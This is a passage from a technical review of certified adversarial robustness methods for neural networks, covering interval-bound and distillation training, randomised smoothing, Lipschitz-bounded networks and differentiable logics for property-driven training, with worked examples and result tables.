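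SABR computes interval bounds over a small box instead of the whole ball. It first runs a PGD attack, then draws a box of radius λε, with λ below 1, around the point the attack finds, shifting the box if needed to keep it inside the ball. In the example above, the attack ends at x = 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the shifted box runs from 0.5 to 0.7, where b is off, so the loss is 0.31, which is the true worst loss.

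SABR would not push b to become stable in this example, but linear relaxation, a stronger verifier, can prove robustness even if b stays unstable. It gives a lower bound of 1 on the original network's margin.

TAPS keeps the whole perturbation ball and splits the network in two. It passes intervals through the first layers, then runs PGD on the remaining layers within the box of hidden values that the intervals allow. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box.

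CC-IBP and MTL-IBP work with weighted averages. As De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out, CC-IBP averages the margins before it computes the loss:

mixed margin = (1 − α) · margin under attack + α · interval margin.

MTL-IBP averages the two losses instead. In both methods, α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure IBP. In the example, the margin under attack is 1 and the interval margin is −0.5. The CC-IBP loss is therefore 0.31 at α = 0, 0.36 at α = 0.1, 0.58 at α = 0.5 and 0.97 at α = 1. At α = 0.1, the gradient that pushes b towards being stable is only about 5% as strong as with pure IBP.

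In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) lowered this weight, α, from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a similar loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes than CIFAR-10. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell steeply once the interval term became too weak to keep the network's robustness provable.

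The useful values of α are probably so small because interval margins can be enormous. If the margin under attack is 2 and the interval margin is −1,000, an α of 0.001 reduces the mixed margin to about 1.

How strongly training should push for tight interval bounds depends on the perturbation radius ε. Mao and colleagues compared certified accuracy with propagation tightness, which measures how exact the interval bounds are. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the methods with the lowest tightness had the highest certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, there was no clear relation between the two, and all methods produced networks with much higher tightness. Pushing less for tight interval bounds is therefore safest when ε is small and the verifier is precise enough to compensate for looser ones.

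### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs or internal values as well as to predict the labels. In both methods, the teacher is accurate and robust but hard to certify, and the student has the same architecture.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds to the CC-IBP loss a penalty on the squared distance between the teacher's features (the values that enter the last layer) on the clean image and the student's features on perturbed versions of it. The largest such distance is as hard to compute as the worst loss, so the method again mixes the value at an attacked input with interval limits, using the same weight α.

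Averaged over six training runs, CC-Dist improved on plain CC-IBP as follows.

| Dataset and ε | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 69.03% → 70.62% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 36.06% → 36.40% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 30.00% → 32.30% | 26.45% → 27.61% |

At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy is statistically clear. In the other two rows, attack accuracy rose more than certified accuracy, which suggests the student became more robust but the proofs did not become tighter. On TinyImageNet, the gap between the two measures widened from 3.6 to 4.7 points.

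AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares class probabilities instead of features. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α · interval loss,

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. An ordinary label tells the network to make the correct class certain, so the attack part of the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit. A teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives one class 80% and another 10%, the best difference between the student's two scores is ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they don't measure its smoothness separately.

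The student has to be trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, without any interval loss, Melis and colleagues trained one student to match the teacher on clean images only. Its accuracy under attack was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. Another student, given attacked images and trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean versions, reached 73.62%. The teacher also has to be robust, since De Palma got worse results from ordinarily trained teachers.

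It is less certain which of the two methods is better. When Melis and colleagues ran both with the same teacher, settings and verifier at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%, but CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy, 81.04% to 79.21%. CC-Dist had certified more images in De Palma's own experiments, 64.43% on average. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning, of the teacher as well as the settings, might narrow the gap in certified images.

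### Certified accuracy and its price

The results below are all for networks with the same seven-layer convolutional design. The PGD, IBP and MTL-IBP figures are from Mao and colleagues, the CC-Dist figures are from De Palma, and the AD-CERT figures are from Melis and colleagues. All three verifiers use branch and bound.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean | Attack | Certified | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
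| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images | MN-BaB |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | MN-BaB |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | MN-BaB |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | OVAL |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | α,β-CROWN |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | 0 of 10 images | MN-BaB |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | MN-BaB |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | MN-BaB |
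| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | OVAL |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | α,β-CROWN |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images | MN-BaB |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% | MN-BaB |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% | MN-BaB |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | OVAL |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | α,β-CROWN |

Mao and colleagues tested only ten images for each PGD network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and report a certified accuracy of approximately zero. With ten failures out of ten, the true share of certifiable images could still be as high as a quarter. De Palma's teacher networks give a better estimate because he ran OVAL on 500 images for each, with a limit of 600 seconds. OVAL certified 1.2% of images at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet images were somewhat easier than average,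 since CC-Dist reached 32.6% on them, but adversarial training still clearly produced some certifiable robustness there.

De Palma trained these teachers with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. This penalty had helped a great deal on Xiao and colleagues' small MNIST network, but it was far from enough on this larger CIFAR-10 network.

After pure IBP training, the verifier can prove robustness for almost every image on which the network is robust. At 2/255, attack accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by only 0.11 points. But attack accuracy is 16 points lower than after PGD training, so the network is robust on fewer images. Certified accuracy is still higher than after PGD training, entirely because the proofs are easier.

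MTL-IBP recovers much of that loss. Compared with pure IBP at 2/255, it gains 11 points of clean accuracy, 12 points of attack accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy. The gains on TinyImageNet are about as large. The verifier leaves more images undecided, but far more images are robust.

Certified training can make a network more robust to attacks than PGD training does. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, TAPS reached 94.66% accuracy under attack, compared with 93.83% for PGD. Its certified accuracy was 93.95%, and its clean accuracy was less than one point below PGD's. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and a more advanced form of adversarial training reached 95.02% accuracy under attack in the same comparison.

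The networks also have fewer unstable neurons, which should help a complete verifier. Mao and colleagues estimated the share by sampling 50 points in each ball and counting the neurons that were active at some points and inactive at others. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as that advanced form of adversarial training.

The loss of clean accuracy depends strongly on ε. Compared with PGD training at 2/255, pure IBP loses 21 points of clean accuracy, MTL-IBP 10, AD-CERT 9 and CC-Dist 7. On TinyImageNet, the same methods lose 20, 11, 7 and 3 points. The distilled CC-Dist networks lose the least at these radii, although part of the difference between methods reflects how their developers chose to balance clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues find that SABR tends to be better when high clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP when certified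 accuracy does.

At 8/255, pure IBP lowers clean accuracy by 30 points and the newer methods lower it by 24 to 25, but the best certified accuracy among the newer methods is only 0.56 points higher than pure IBP's. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius. SortNet, which uses sorting operations instead of ReLUs so that its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy there.

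Some images also seem to be hard for every method. Mao and colleagues found that all six certified-training methods they compared failed on 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. If the methods had failed independently, the researchers would have expected no such images.

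## Does adversarial training help certificates based on noise or Lipschitz bounds?

Adversarial training helps certificates based on random noise if the attack used in training targets the same classifier as the certificate. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% for input changes within a straight-line distance of 0.5. Lipschitz certificates use a bound on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. Standard adversarial training does not control this bound, so researchers build it into the network's layers and then train for large margins without any attack.

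Noise-based and Lipschitz certificates do not propagate bounds through individual neurons, so unstable ReLUs do not loosen them. Both mostly limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the whole perturbation instead of the largest change to any one value (ℓ∞). With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value from black to white, 100 values by 0.1 each, or 1,000 values by about 0.03 each.

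### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a "smoothed" classifier from any trained network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often on noisy copies of the input. In each copy, every pixel value changes by its own random amount, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Earlier work had proved that small perturbations cannot change the result of such a vote, but the proven radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote alone can guarantee. For two classes it is

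R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is a lower limit on the probability that the base classifier gives the top class on a noisy copy. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The radius rises to 1.16 at p = 0.99 and falls to 0.13 at p = 0.6, and there is no guarantee at p = 0.5. The formula holds for more than two classes, but a version that includes the runner-up's probability can give a larger radius.

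The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. Suppose we know only that the base classifier gives class A on 90% of the noisy copies. As the input moves in a given direction, A's share of the vote falls fastest if the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, 0.64 from the original input. After a move of length d, A's share is then Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), which is 68% at d = 0.4 and 50% at d = 0.64, where the vote can flip. The base classifier might be this one, so nobody can prove a larger radius from σ and p alone.

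For a deep network, nobody can compute the probability exactly either, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify a few noisy copies (typically 100) and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify many new copies (typically 100,000) and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate p from the count, so that the true probability is at least p with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

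The certificate is therefore statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of certifying an input that is not robust. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, p is only about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base network may still have an adversarial example very close to the image, so anyone who relies on the certificate also has to use the vote for predictions.

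The base classifier affects the radius only through p, and its weights don't affect the sampling time. Training can therefore help only by making the network classify more of the noisy copies correctly. Ordinary networks handle Gaussian noise badly (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025), so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, their classifiers' accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

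### Attacking the vote during training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training to this method. (Four of them also wrote the study of the convex relaxation barrier.) Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for a perturbation that lowers the correct class's average probability over the noisy copies. In symbols, it maximises

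−log( average over the noise of the correct class's probability ).

An earlier attack had maximised the average of the logarithms instead, and it worked poorly. An example with ten noisy copies and two classes shows why. Perturbation A leaves the correct class's probability at 0.9 on nine copies and reduces it to one in a million on the tenth. Perturbation B reduces it to 0.4 on all ten. The average loss is higher for A (1.48 against 0.92) because the tenth copy dominates it, but the correct class still wins the vote nine to one. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.21 for A and 0.92 for B, so maximising it selects B, which makes the wrong class win the vote.

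For each training image, Salman and colleagues draw one to eight noise samples and run one to ten attack steps, using the same noise at every step. They then train the base network on the perturbed image with each noise sample added. Each attack step requires a pass through the network for every noise sample, so training takes a lot of compute. The certification procedure is unchanged.

They used the same network designs as Cohen and colleagues. The certified accuracies below are for the best network at each radius, measured on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images.

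| Radius | CIFAR-10, noise alone | CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | ImageNet, noise alone | ImageNet, SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 49% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% | 28% |
| 3.0 | – | – | 12% | 20% |

Part of this gain may come from Salman and colleagues choosing from many more settings than Cohen and colleagues tried. Comparing single CIFAR-10 networks with the same noise level, σ = 0.25, is fairer. The SmoothAdv networks in this comparison were all trained with two attack steps and one noise sample.

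| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| SmoothAdv, attack radius 0.25 | 77% | 65% | 51% | 39% |
| SmoothAdv, attack radius 1 | 64% | 59% | 53% | 45% |
| SmoothAdv, attack radius 2 | 53% | 49% | 46% | 42% |

Training against a weak attack raised certified accuracy at all three radii without reducing clean accuracy. Training against stronger attacks greatly reduced clean accuracy, and the strongest attack gave worse results than the medium one throughout.

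SmoothAdv made the smoothed classifiers more robust, not just easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of classifiers trained with SmoothAdv was higher than the accuracy under attack of classifiers trained on noise alone. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, so tighter certificates for the noise-trained classifiers could not have produced this result.

Standard adversarial training helps less than SmoothAdv. When Salman and colleagues attacked the base network instead of the vote, with or without adding noise afterwards, the smoothed classifiers had noticeably lower certified accuracy. A network can resist perturbations of a clean image and still classify noisy copies of it inconsistently.

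Abstention rates show the same improvement in the vote. For the networks with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the procedure abstained on 15.2% of images after noise training and 3.3% after SmoothAdv.

Smoothing can also certify a cube by certifying a ball that contains it. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values, the cube for ε = 2/255 fits inside a ball of radius 2/255 · √3072, or about 0.43. At that radius, Salman and colleagues' best network had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The recent networks in the previous section, trained on deterministic bounds, reached about 65% certified accuracy and 79% to 82% clean accuracy, but they were much smaller and their guarantees were not statistical.

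At ε = 8/255 the order reverses, with smoothing certifying about 25% of images and bound-based training about 35%. The ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the cube, so the smoothing certificate also has to cover many perturbations outside the cube, such as those that change a few pixels by far more than 8/255.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Since 2020, researchers have also raised p by putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. They now use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise to the image, removing it with an existing diffusion model, and giving the cleaned image to an existing classifier. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as the base classifier, so the same formula applies.

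With this approach, the classifier needs neither noise training nor adversarial training, because it receives nearly clean images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the approach's performance as state of the art. The cleaned images can still differ systematically from the classifier's training images, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* tries to correct this "covariate shift". In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the input also guides the denoising, which requires a new proof because information about the input is used again at each of many steps.

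All these methods still need thousands of network passes to certify one image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that this heavy computation and the small chance of a false certificate make smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. They are promoting a deterministic alternative, and a 0.1% chance of error may be acceptable elsewhere. But the computation is a real obstacle for any system that must certify its answers as it runs.

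### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. Salman and colleagues prove that smoothing produces such a function. If q(x) is the probability of a class on noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(q(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this constant gives the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) again.

For a network with a known constant, no sampling is necessary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius in straight-line distance as

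R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 accounts for one score falling while another rises. If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L is 1, the radius is 0.99. One pass through the network gives both the answer and the certificate.

A useful value of L is hard to find. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, and a ReLU's constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually much too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With five such pairs in a row, the product is 1,024 and the certified radius in the example falls from 0.99 to about 0.001.

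Adversarial training of an ordinary network does not directly address this problem. As with interval bounds, the attack depends on what the network computes, while the product also depends on how that computation is split across the layers. A network can also be easy to certify without being robust. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which is easy to certify even when its margins are tiny.

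Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore use layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing lengths, so that the product of the layers' constants is a tight bound on the network's constant. LipNeXt also replaces the ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some of its inputs and leaves the rest unchanged.

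Gradient descent would normally make the matrices lose their orthogonality. Most earlier methods avoid this by calculating each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the extra computation during training as limited, whereas Hu and colleagues call it substantial. Hu and colleagues instead multiply each matrix by a small rotation at every training step and correct the accumulated rounding errors once per epoch.

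Once L is fixed at 1, training has to produce large margins. An image is certified at radius ε if its margin is above √2 · ε, so a loss function can subtract that amount from the margin before computing the usual loss, without running an attack. This is close to adversarial training of the linear classifier discussed earlier, where the worst perturbation also lowers the margin by a known amount. Hu and colleagues use a loss of this type, called EMMA, and on ImageNet they train with radii up to 1.5 times the test radius.

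Certified accuracy can rise without the decision boundary moving. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the input is at 1, and the certificate uses a Lipschitz bound of 1. A score of 0.3x then certifies a radius of 0.3 and a score of x certifies a radius of 1, although both classifiers give the same answers everywhere.

### Extra data and larger networks

Hu and colleagues compared their networks with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. The table includes BRONet, a Lipschitz-bounded network from 2025, and AOL, an older one. "Extra data" means additional training images generated by a diffusion model.

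| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra data | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
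| LipNeXt, extra data | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra data improved certified accuracy more than the newer design did. It raised the certified accuracy of the LipNeXt network with 256 million weights by 11.6 points at a radius of 108/255. With extra data, that network was only 0.4 points ahead of BRONet, which has about a quarter as many weights. Without extra data, making LipNeXt larger lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

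The effect of the loss function is harder to judge because BRONet introduced both a new loss and new layers, and these comparisons do not separate the two.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the leading methods for straight-line distance, and mentions a hybrid of the two. Smoothing is still well ahead of Lipschitz-bounded networks at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifiers from 2019 certified 58% of images at radius 0.5 without extra data and 63% with it. The best LipNeXt network certified 55.8% at a smaller radius, 108/255 (about 0.42).

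The gap is wider on ImageNet. At radius 1, a LipNeXt network with two billion weights certified 22.4% of images, 8 points more than the earlier Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison. SmoothAdv had certified 45% at the same radius in 2019. Even at the much smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), LipNeXt certified only 41.2%. Its certificates are deterministic and need one pass through the network, while each SmoothAdv certificate took about 100,000 passes.

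## How is a logical requirement turned into a training loss?

Property-driven training starts from a requirement of the form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). The precondition P becomes a region of inputs, which an attack searches for violations. The postcondition Q becomes an extra loss that grows as the network's output f(x) gets further from satisfying Q. Training lowers both this loss at the worst input the attack finds and the ordinary loss on the data. Researchers call a set of rules for turning Q into such a loss a differentiable logic.

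### A box and an "or"

One requirement for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks is that if the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest (worst) score of the five advisories. The system recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

Take "distant" to mean at least 55,947 feet away, and "much slower" to mean that the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more and the intruder at 60 or less. P is then

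distance ≥ 55,947 and own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60.

In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues translate each of these limits into a box. If a limit doesn't mention an input, such as the intruder's direction, the box covers that input's default range, which they infer from the data. "And" becomes the overlap of two boxes, "or" becomes their union, and "not" becomes everything outside a box. Here the three limits give a single five-dimensional box.

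A box needs constant limits, so it cannot express "much slower", which compares two speeds. The formula uses two fixed limits instead. An aircraft at 1,100 feet per second and an intruder at 40 fall outside the box, although the intruder is much slower.

The postcondition is that at least one other advisory scores as high as "clear of conflict" or higher:

clear ≤ weak left, or clear ≤ weak right, or clear ≤ strong left, or clear ≤ strong right.

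Flinkow and colleagues explain that requirements for controllers often contain an "or" because engineers want to rule out an unsafe action without prescribing which of the other actions the controller should take.

### The same formula in three logics

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only the two weak turns, with invented scores of 5 for "clear of conflict", 3 for "weak left" and 4 for "weak right". Both parts of the formula are false. The first, 5 ≤ 3, misses by 2, and the second, 5 ≤ 4, by 1.

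DL2, which Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, was one of the first differentiable logics made for neural networks. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives its rules:

- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), so zero means true
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses
- "A or B" becomes their product.

A table in the 2025 framework swaps the sum and the product, giving the product for "and" and the sum for "or". That can't be right, because zero loss means true and a product is zero whenever one factor is zero, so "and" would count as true when only one part held.

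Fuzzy logics use degrees of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller degree and "or" takes the larger. For positive scores, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) assigns the comparison a ≤ b a degree of 1 when it holds and 1 − (a − b)/(a + b) when it does not. The two parts of the example get degrees of 0.75 and 0.89.

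The newest of the three is Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested on small image classifiers. It keeps the plain difference a − b as the loss for a ≤ b, so a true comparison has a negative loss instead of zero. For parts with losses u and v, the connectives are

"and": (1/p) · ln(e^(pu) + e^(pv))

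"or": −(1/p) · ln(e^(−pu) + e^(−pv)).

As the setting p grows, "and" approaches the larger loss and "or" the smaller one.

The gradients in the table show how fast the value of the whole formula changes with the value of each part, "weak left" first.

| Logic | Value of "or" | Gradients | Value of "and" | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | loss 2 | 1 and 2 | loss 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Gödel | truth 0.89 | 0 and 1 | truth 0.75 | 1 and 0 |
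| QLL, p = 1 | loss 0.69 | 0.27 and 0.73 | loss 2.31 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

For an "or", it makes sense to work mostly on the part closer to being true, and training with either DL2 or QLL does this. For an "and", training with QLL works mostly on the part further from being true, while training with DL2 treats both parts alike. With Gödel logic, training always works on only one part.

The full requirement has four parts, and with DL2's product, the gradient for each part is the product of the other three misses. If each part misses by 10, each gradient is 10 · 10 · 10 = 1,000. If each misses by 0.1, each gradient is 0.001, so training almost stops just before the requirement holds. QLL's gradient for each of four equal parts is 0.25 in both cases.

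DL2 also has no rule for "not". *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) traces this to DL2's range of values. Every true formula has loss zero, whether it holds by a wide or narrow margin, so its loss can't be used to calculate how false its negation is. Users instead push the "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, so that "not (a ≤ b)" becomes b < a. In QLL, "not" changes the sign of a formula's value.

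DL2 translates "P implies Q" as "not P or Q", so the whole requirement could in principle go into one formula, without a box. But DL2 translates "or" by multiplying the two losses, and the loss for "not P" is close to zero just inside the edge of the region where P holds. The total loss would therefore be close to zero there too, even where the network violated Q badly. Searching a box avoids this because the loss no longer includes P.

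### What a low loss guarantees

A translation is sound if a value that stands for "true" guarantees that the formula is true. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) proves soundness for DL2 and Gödel logic. DL2 is sound because a sum of non-negative losses is zero only if every loss is zero, and a product is zero only if at least one factor is zero.

A true statement can still get a degree of truth below 1. For example, "not (5 ≤ 3)" is true, but Ślusarz and colleagues compute a degree of only 0.25 for it in Gödel logic, because 5 ≤ 3 gets 0.75. Training on this loss would keep adjusting the network even when its output was already correct.

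*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) argues that DL2's guarantee applies only when the loss is exactly zero, which training practically never achieves. The guarantee also doesn't explain why lowering the loss from 2 to 1 should bring a network closer to meeting the requirement, although it does in experiments.

QLL guarantees that a formula is true exactly when its loss is zero or less, but only in the limit of infinite p. At finite p, the connectives have an error of at most (ln 2)/p for two parts and (ln 4)/p for four. Suppose both parts of the "or" are false, each with a loss of 0.1. At p = 1, the loss of the "or" is 0.1 − 0.69 = −0.59, which wrongly indicates that the formula is true. At p = 10, it is 0.03, which is correctly positive. For "and", the error is harmless because it can only give a true formula a positive loss.

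Nobody uses the loss as a proof, which limits how much these errors matter. Even an exact loss would describe only the inputs where it was evaluated, so the verifier would still have to check the original formula over the whole box.

### Shadow-lifting

The zeros in the Gödel row reflect a known weakness of "and" rules based on the minimum. If training repairs the "weak right" part of the "and", the truth value stays at 0.75 because it depends only on the worse part. In DL2, the same repair lowers the loss from 3 to 2.

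*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020), a paper on learning robot tasks, named the missing property "shadow-lifting". An "and" is shadow-lifting if improving any one part improves the whole. Formally, the derivative of the whole with respect to each part must be positive wherever all the parts have the same non-zero value.

They also showed that no operation on numbers can be shadow-lifting while obeying two ordinary laws of logic for "and", idempotence and associativity. Idempotence means that "A and A" has the same value as A, and associativity means that "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)".

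For a smooth operation a ∧ b, this follows from a short calculation. The two laws together give

a ∧ (a ∧ b) = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ b.

If b rises slightly from a point where a and b are equal, a ∧ b rises at some rate s. In the equation a ∧ (a ∧ b) = a ∧ b, the change in b goes through the operation twice on the left, so the left side rises at a rate of s², while the right side rises at a rate of s. Hence s² = s, and since shadow-lifting requires s to be positive, s = 1. The same argument gives a rate of 1 for the first input. If both inputs rise together, a ∧ b must therefore rise at a rate of 2, but idempotence means that a ∧ a = a, which rises at a rate of 1.

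Each logic therefore involves a trade-off. The table includes a fourth logic, STL, which Varnai and Dimarogonas designed and named after signal temporal logic.

| Logic | Rule for "and" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | minimum | yes | yes | no |
| DL2 | sum | no | yes | yes |
| STL | formula with exponential weights | yes | no | yes |
| QLL | smoothed maximum of the losses | to within (ln 2)/p | yes | yes |

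In DL2, writing the same condition twice doubles its loss, so how a requirement is written affects training. In STL, the result depends on how the parts of a requirement are grouped, so users have to combine all the parts in one step.

Ślusarz and colleagues reported in 2023 that the original proof of the theorem failed in their formal framework, and they left the question open. Affeldt and colleagues, who checked many properties of these logics with a computer proof assistant, accept the result.

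It is less clear how much shadow-lifting matters in training. Product logic, another fuzzy logic, multiplies degrees of truth and is shadow-lifting, but in the 2026 experiments it did only about as well as the fuzzy logics that are not shadow-lifting. All of these logics use degrees between 0 and 1, and their losses are flat once a requirement holds. This flatness may harm training more than a lack of shadow-lifting does.

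### Searching for violations

With the box and the loss in place, the 2025 framework trains the network on

λ · (ordinary loss on the data) + (1 − λ) · (largest loss for Q at any input in the box).

A modified PGD attack estimates the second term. It works as in adversarial training, except that it increases the loss for Q and clips each input variable to its own limits after every step. Unless the inputs have already been rescaled, the step size for each variable must be scaled to the width of the box in that dimension, because one variable may be a distance in tens of thousands of feet and another an angle in radians.

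If the loss is zero wherever the requirement holds, this attack has no gradient to follow from a starting point that satisfies the requirement. Suppose there is one input x between 0 and 1, and the score of "clear of conflict" exceeds the highest other score by x − 0.6. The requirement fails for every x above 0.6. If the attack starts at x = 0.3, the DL2 loss is max(−0.3, 0) = 0. The loss is also zero at nearby points, so the gradient is zero, and the attack stays at 0.3 and finds no violations to train on. The QLL loss at the same point is −0.3 with a gradient of 1, so the attack increases x until it passes 0.6.

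In experiments from 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks to keep the correct class's score above a threshold for every input within ε = 0.1. When they attacked the DL2-trained networks using the DL2 loss, they found no violations around any test image, but attacking the same networks using the QLL loss revealed violations for 37% of the images. On pictures of clothing, with a larger ε, the figures were 0% and 61%, respectively.

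The contrast was even greater for Gödel logic, where the requirement was that the correct class keep the highest score on MNIST within ε = 0.2. An attack with the Gödel loss succeeded on 5% of the images, and an attack with the QLL loss succeeded on 99.7%. This is much like the gradient masking described earlier, except that the flat region comes from the loss rather than the network. A constraint can therefore look almost perfectly learned when researchers test it with the loss they used for training.

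The threshold requirement contains no "and" or "or", so the connectives can't explain DL2's result there. Flinkow and colleagues suggest two causes, which their tests don't separate: the vanishing gradient, and QLL's range of values being closer to that of the ordinary loss.

### Balancing the two losses

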